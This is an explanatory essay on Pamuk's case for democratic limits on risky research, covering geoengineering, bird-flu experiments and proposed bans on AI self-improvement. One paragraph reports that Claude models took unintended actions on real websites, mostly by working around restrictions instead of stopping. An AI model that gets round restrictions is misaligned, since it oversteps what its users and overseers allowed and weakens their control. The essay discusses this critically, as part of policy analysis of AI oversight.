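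The argument's first premise, that research "will lead" to spraying, is also unrealistically strong. Suppose that research raises the chance of spraying from 5 to 30 per cent. The premise is then false, but the extra 25 percentage points are still a reason to worry, and somebody has to weigh that added risk against what the research might achieve.

Pamuk does not settle the slippery-slope argument, but she concludes that a democracy would be permitted to restrict research while these doubts remain. A society with this right could still decide to let the research go ahead.

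### What she borrows from medical ethics

Pamuk's model is the regulation of experiments on people. At American institutions that receive federal money, a review board must approve such experiments in advance. The boards follow the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report: respect for participants, usually through informed consent; beneficence, which means avoiding harm and maximising benefit; and a fair distribution of burdens. These rules prevent scientists from learning many useful things, yet people widely accept them. She makes two changes to adapt them to new technologies.

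Pamuk first argues that more kinds of harm should count. Review boards consider harm to participants but ignore what others may later do with the results. Many scientists would defend this, and she quotes one, Lewis Wolpert, who argued that science only tells us how the world is and that dangers arise when people apply it. She thinks this may be a safe assumption for clinical research, which generally improves our understanding of health, but not for a project whose whole purpose is to build a risky technology. With aerosol injection, there may not be a clear line between research and use, since a large enough field experiment would amount to deployment.

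A researcher might still complain that she is losing her freedom because of what a government may do with her work. Pamuk replies that these dangers are foreseeable by definition, and that people can be reckless or negligent about harm they do not intend. The researcher's share of responsibility does not reduce the government's blame for spraying.

Pamuk would require clear and substantial evidence of short-term harms, but for long-term harms she would accept plausible scenarios as enough. This is understandable, since nobody can have strong evidence about the climate of 2080. But under this rule, a government could act most easily on the most speculative fears.

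Pamuk's second change is to replace individual consent with a collective decision. A patient can refuse to join a trial that a review board considers safe, and she does not have to prove that her fear is rational. But aerosol injection would affect everyone, so if each person could refuse it, a single objector could stop it for all. Under Pamuk's proposal, a democracy could ban a line of research because its citizens fear the result, even if experts think the evidence of harm is insufficient.

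She defends this by arguing that fears show what people value, and that self-government includes deciding what sort of world to live in. Expert assessments are not a neutral alternative when the science is this uncertain. But she does not think fear always justifies a ban. She argues that citizens should first compare their fears with the available evidence, and that only an "examined fear" should guide them where the evidence does not settle the question.

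The analogy with the patient is weaker than it looks because her refusal leaves other patients free to join the trial, whereas a ban also binds people who wanted the technology and might have benefited from it. But allowing the research exposes frightened people to a risk they rejected. Since somebody loses either way, the choice is political, as Pamuk argues, but public fear should be one consideration and not settle the matter alone. It is also unclear which public should vote. If an American experiment could alter the Indian monsoon, a vote in the United States would be nothing like consent from Indian farmers.

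### Is this the precautionary principle?

Pamuk's position resembles the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. She defends precaution as a choice citizens may make, but rejects it as a standing rule for expert regulators. Such a rule, she argues, treats fear as the right response to every uncertain technology. Most people do not feel that way, and may well accept the risks of some inventions. Past harms from pesticides may justify caution about the next pesticide, but there is no comparable record for aerosol injection.

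Pamuk's view can answer a well-known objection to precaution that she does not discuss herself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because inaction carries risks too. A regulator who must avoid every serious possible harm could not permit research on aerosol injection, which might lead to drought, or ban it, since a ban might leave a dangerously hot world without a remedy. Pamuk does not require citizens to choose the cautious option, so they can decide which of the two dangers they would rather face.

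Pamuk's view gives citizens little help in deciding what to fund or forbid. She cites studies showing that people fear dramatic, uncontrollable risks more than everyday ones with the same expected harm. Voters might therefore give too much weight to the risk of a failed experiment in the stratosphere and too little to another half-degree of warming. A fair public hearing would have to present the dangers of a ban as vividly as those of the research.

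### Lost knowledge, manipulation and research abroad

Pamuk raises three objections herself. The first is that it is usually better to do more research and regulate the technology later. She agrees that waiting will often be wise, but describes cases where it would not be. A country that has spent heavily on a technology may deploy it because changing course has become too expensive. Companies that expect to profit may also capture the regulators, especially when nobody yet knows who will lose out. People have less reason to lobby if the decision is made before they know they will benefit. Citizens may also feel powerless once the technology exists.

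These mechanisms are plausible, but she admits that they are hypotheses and calls for research on how moratoriums have worked. They also don't reduce the benefits lost by stopping research, and a country that stops early may never discover that the technology was safe.

The second objection Pamuk considers is that politicians, scientists and billionaires could manipulate public fear. She answers that they can manipulate hope just as well, and that some scientists have presented geoengineering as a cheap route to utopia. She cites an analysis of news coverage in which men made 97 per cent of the public assertions about geoengineering. She would let citizens question these rival visions in a science court. That would help, but only if the hearing took place before campaigners had persuaded most people.

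The third objection is that scientists elsewhere will carry on. Pamuk thinks a national ban can still work when few people are able to do the research. When she wrote, only one American team was close to large field experiments on aerosol injection, and one researcher estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide worked on the subject. Opposition from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, helped stop a test flight in Sweden in 2021, and Harvard University abandoned its planned experiment in 2024. But in 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments, so the example now supports her argument less well. Pamuk accepts that only an international agreement will work where countries gain an advantage by continuing alone, as with autonomous weapons.

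### The bird flu experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the disputed experiments make dangerous viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

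An American advisory board asked the journals to withhold key details, and in January 2012 flu researchers began a voluntary pause that lasted a year. The board then supported publication, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared in 2012. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing projects case by case. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his science office 120 days to write a replacement policy.

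Pamuk has written little about this case. Her book attributes the 2014 pause to an NIH expert panel and uses it as an example of experts deciding without the public, although the White House announced it. She told Undark that it was very difficult to find any paper trail for the reversal of the pause, and that scientists alone should not make decisions with such large consequences. The first complaint goes too far, because the government held public meetings and published a long risk assessment before it lifted the pause. Her complaint would have been stronger if it had been about what came next, when a federal committee met in private and approved new H5N1 work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. The public learned about the approvals from a report in Science in 2019.

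How her wider argument applies here has to be inferred. The case for restriction looks simpler than it does for aerosol injection, because the experiment itself could start the disaster if an infected laboratory worker took the bus home. The case would therefore not depend on showing that researchers are responsible for what others do with their results. The other passengers would be much like experimental subjects who had never consented. However, her worry about expensive commitments to deployment hardly applies, since no industry is preparing to sell the virus.

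Supporters of the research said that knowing the mutations would help them spot dangerous strains in birds and prepare vaccines, while critics doubted that this was worth the risk of an escape. Pamuk's argument would allow a democracy to side with either group. An elected president's signature on the order would not be enough, since she objects to presidential appointees making unaccountable decisions about grants. Trump's suspension needs the same public debate that she wanted when the government lifted the last one.

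## What her arguments imply for the control of AI

Pamuk's main published work on AI, *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (2023), is an essay about which decisions people can safely leave to machines. In it she reviews two books by philosophers, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* by Brian Cantwell Smith and *The Political Philosophy of AI* by Mark Coeckelbergh. She disagrees with Smith about what follows from the limits of AI, and draws on Coeckelbergh for a way to decide where those limits matter.

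### Reckoning, judgment and the cost of mistakes

Smith argues that AI can reckon but cannot judge. Reckoning means calculating with symbols, without any commitment to whether they describe the world correctly. He defines judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A system with judgment would know the difference between a thing and a description of it, and would care whether the description was right. For example, a program might find tumours in scans more reliably than a radiologist, yet not understand that the scan belongs to a patient or that missing a tumour could kill her.

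Smith thinks no current approach to AI is heading towards judgment. His claim is about how a system relates to the world, so the great improvement in AI since his 2019 book does not by itself refute it. Pamuk is wary of such definitions because they tend to change as machines improve. In the eighteenth century people admired brilliant mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but once machines could calculate, people commonly dismissed it as mindless. She also cites a 1920s study in which 14 experts defined intelligence by abilities such as abstract thinking and learning. In 2023 she thought AI already displayed these abilities impressively.

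She therefore asks what practical difference the definition makes. For Smith, AI's lack of judgment means we should use it only where we are ready to take responsibility for every inference it makes and all the data it uses. Pamuk objects that people often fail to exercise judgment too. Smith admits this but replies that complaints about the state of public debate show we still remember the standard. Pamuk calls this reply "hardly reassuring". Someone applying for a disability benefit gains nothing from a caseworker's capacity for judgment if the caseworker is too tired or prejudiced to use it.

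Pamuk would decide where to use AI by comparing how often people and machines make mistakes and how much damage those mistakes do. She concludes that we may sometimes be better off removing the human, even from decisions that seem to require judgment.

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year. Its caseworkers wrongly reject 300 honest claims and approve 50 fraudulent ones, while a program would wrongly reject 100 and approve 120. The program makes 130 fewer mistakes overall. It wrongly rejects 200 fewer honest claims but approves 70 more fraudulent ones, so it is the better choice unless approving a fraudulent claim is more than about 2.9 times as bad as rejecting an honest one (200/70). A statistician can't settle that question, because it calls for a value judgment like the ones the café owner and the father made about the well.

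Pamuk's argument also relied on the assumption, which she stated in 2023, that AI did not seem to be "willfully subversive, cruel, manipulative, or self-interested (for now)". In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Pamuk's test counts damage whatever the motive, so it applies to these actions even though they are not evidence of malice. But an error rate from past cases may understate the danger, because a fault in a widely used model could affect every office at once, while a dishonest caseworker affects only one.

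### Political decisions and technical ones

Smith does not explain how to tell which tasks need judgment and which need only reckoning. Pamuk finds a possible answer in Coeckelbergh, who draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that people develop judgment by looking at a shared world from other citizens' points of view. Pamuk infers that political decisions need judgment, while reckoning is enough for purely technical ones. Coeckelbergh does not draw this conclusion himself, but he thinks the problems AI raises are almost always political. If he is right, Pamuk's inference implies that most decisions about AI need judgment.

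This rule fits awkwardly with the rest of her work. If even technical advice contains value judgments, as her book argues, few decisions are purely technical, and her rule would keep machines out of almost every decision. Yet her comparison of errors would let machines take over some decisions that need judgment. The rule also looks a little like the division-of-labour view, with machines in place of experts.

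The two ideas are easier to reconcile if they apply to different decisions. Citizens or their representatives could decide whether the benefits office should use the program, and how bad a fraud is compared with a wrongful rejection. The program would then handle individual claims. Pamuk does not propose this arrangement, but it would leave the political choices to the public without a human checking every case, provided the public could later change those choices.

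That may be difficult in practice. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) describes an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud in Kentucky. Even after officials withdrew it, social work there remained automated and social workers had lost skills. A fair comparison of harms would have to include this loss, which does not appear in any count of wrong decisions.

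Keeping an official formally in charge is not enough either. Coeckelbergh worries that people will accept an AI recommendation because they cannot see how the system reached it and the statistics behind it seem beyond dispute. Pamuk adds that calculation was replacing judgment long before modern AI, and compares Smith's fears with older ones about technocracy. If she is right, removing the AI system would not restore judgment to an office that already made its decisions by formula.

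### What she has said about who controls AI

Pamuk says little directly about control, and what she does say mostly concerns weapons. In *Risk and Fear*, she gives killer robots as an example of a technology whose risks have led to calls to end research. Cole reports that she argues in her book for banning certain weapons systems, but complains that she does not mention the military's influence over what scientists study.

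Her other work on AI is more about information and prediction. The University of Oxford's page lists the article *The Promises and Perils of Predictive Politics* (2022). According to OxTalks, she spoke at two Oxford events on AI and democracy in January 2024, one of them alongside Coeckelbergh. In March 2025 she gave a talk in Cambridge that Talks.cam lists as *Search Engines and Democracy's Information Dilemma*.

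Pamuk comes closest to addressing company control in her 2026 essay on saving science. She criticises a report by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, and warns that relying heavily on AI and shifting research money to the private sector would further erode the public interest that publicly funded science should serve. Her warning is about science policy, and she does not appear to have published a view on whether companies, experts or voters should decide which AI systems anyone may build.

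Pamuk's proposals on research funding offer limited help with controlling AI, because private companies pay for much of the most advanced research. Voters who set priorities for public grants would have little influence over a company that spends its own money. Levie identifies privately funded research as a gap in Pamuk's analysis. Extending her ideas to AI therefore has to rely mainly on her case for restricting research.

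### A ban on using AI to improve AI

Some American politicians want to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Pamuk has not discussed such a ban, so what follows applies her ideas to it and does not report her own view.

The proposal seems to meet her main conditions for restricting research. AI that speeds up its own development might bring large benefits, such as cures for diseases. It might also improve faster than people could check it, so that a dangerous flaw in one system passed into its successors, perhaps with catastrophic results. The consequences would also affect people who had never used AI. Since Pamuk asks only for plausible scenarios of long-term harm, supporters of the ban would not have to prove that such harm would occur.

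In one respect the case for restriction is stronger here than for aerosol injection, because the research is already a use of the technology. Scientists can study sulphate particles in a laboratory without cooling the planet, but the obvious way to find out whether an AI system can improve AI is to have it do so.

The ban would be harder to define, however. Programmers use AI to write all kinds of code, including code for new AI systems. A law against all such help would stop much ordinary work, while one that banned only fully automatic research might achieve very little, because a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without reading it.

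In Pamuk's science court, citizens would frame the question through a petition. They might ask whether the government should ban research in which AI develops more capable AI without human direction. Jurors could easily support that ban but oppose one on all use of AI in AI research, so the wording could decide the result. AI companies could also pay for a petition with a question that suited them, which would make Cole's worry about affluent citizens much more serious.

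The petitioners might call computer scientists who study how AI systems evade controls, and perhaps former employees of AI companies. The court's government-paid staff would have to argue against the ban, and so defend research that companies carry out for profit. They would probably need those companies' scientists as witnesses, since few other people know what the newest systems can do.

The jurors could decide how much risk to accept for faster medical progress, and whether they want machines to direct research at all. Pamuk would give weight to their fears once the jurors had compared those fears with the evidence. But they could not avoid the factual dispute. Suppose they all agree to tolerate at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but one expert puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The jurors still have to decide whom to believe, without a long record of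 similar cases to check either figure against.

### Regulators, Congress or the companies

Most of the leading American proposals would give such decisions to officials. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

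Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress itself to decide. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has also said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

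Pamuk's criticism of expert committees would apply to the proposed regulator. Its staff would have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to block a model, which is partly a political choice. Congress has more authority to make that choice, but it could pass a ban without anyone having cross-examined the experts in front of citizens. A science court could advise either the regulator or Congress. For instance, its jury could recommend how cautious the regulator should be, and the regulator could apply that standard to each model.

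A rule about release would also come too late to prevent self-improvement, because a company can use a model for its own research without ever releasing it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. For preventing self-improvement, Pamuk's preference for deciding at the research stage makes more sense than a check just before a product goes on sale. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities come closer to her approach.

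Leaving the decision to companies would fit her arguments least. Their scientists may know most about the models, but this does not entitle them to choose the risks that everyone else must bear, and the companies profit from continuing the work. A company might well choose to hold back a dangerous model, but the public would still have no say if it decided to release the next one.

### Speed, secrecy and foreign rivals

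A court that takes months to collect signatures and hear evidence cannot examine every new model before a company uses it. Legislation can be slow too, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. But the court does not have to examine every model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that democratic control does not require the public to guide every technical decision, and that democracies should limit the number of bodies they set up for this purpose because deliberation takes substantial resources. A jury could recommend a general rule and leave a regulator to apply it. The rule may go out of date quickly, so somebody would need the power to call the jury back.

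Secrecy is a more serious problem for Pamuk, because she relies on opposing experts to notice what a scientist has left out. They cannot do this if only the company has seen the test results. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recommends public registers of the AI systems that governments use, such as those in Helsinki and Amsterdam, but a jury could not learn from a register entry whether an unreleased model was dangerous. Government evaluators inside the companies could testify about that. Some of their evidence would have to stay private, such as details of how to make a weapon, and every closed session would weaken the public scrutiny the court is supposed to provide.

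The evaluators would also reduce the court's dependence on witnesses who work for the companies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that experts can capture a citizens' assembly unless it can hear from competing experts. Pamuk lets each side choose its own experts, but this helps only if there are enough independent experts to choose from. Her defence of publicly funded science is relevant here because universities with enough computing power to study advanced AI could train experts who do not need a company's salary. Excluding company scientists altogether would be a mistake, because the jurors need to hear what they know. The jurors could allow for these scientists' interests if the scientists had to disclose who pays them.

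International competition could undermine a national ban even if the hearing went well. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits lost through a ban count as 1 and a catastrophe counts as 100, so that a ban is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. If every leading country stopped, the chance might fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would justify the ban, but if only the United States stopped, it might fall only to 2.5 per cent, which would not. The chance could even rise if a less careful country took the lead. A jury that reasoned this way would favour a treaty and oppose acting alone, but it could not express that view in a yes-or-no vote on a national ban.

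Pamuk accepts the need for a treaty in such cases. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* offers some hope that fear can help produce one, citing the treaty that bans biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. Inspectors for an AI treaty could probably find large data centres, but would have more trouble working out what researchers were doing inside them.

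### Annette Zimmermann on companies and journalists

In *How to really democratize AI*, Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, challenges the idea of an arms race itself. She objects that many people let technology companies decide alone because they think only those companies can beat undemocratic rivals. She wants citizens to influence AI well before companies build and deploy it. She starts from corporate power, which Cole thinks Pamuk neglects, and relies more on journalists and activists than on a new institution. For example, several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names that hide its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse. Journalists can tell the public about such deals and press for a debate before officials sign them.

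Zimmermann responds to the objection that democracies often decide badly by arguing that control by corporate boards is worse and that the failings of democratic institutions are a reason to repair them. She does not compare the results of democratic and corporate control, as Pamuk's test of errors and costs would require. But her point is partly about legitimacy, and a board would still not answer to the people it affected even if it made excellent decisions.

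Journalists could help Pamuk's court by uncovering what companies are doing, which might prompt citizens to start a petition. The court could then question a company's scientists in public. For this to work with AI, the court would probably need the legal power to summon witnesses and documents from unwilling companies, a power that Pamuk's design does not emphasise.
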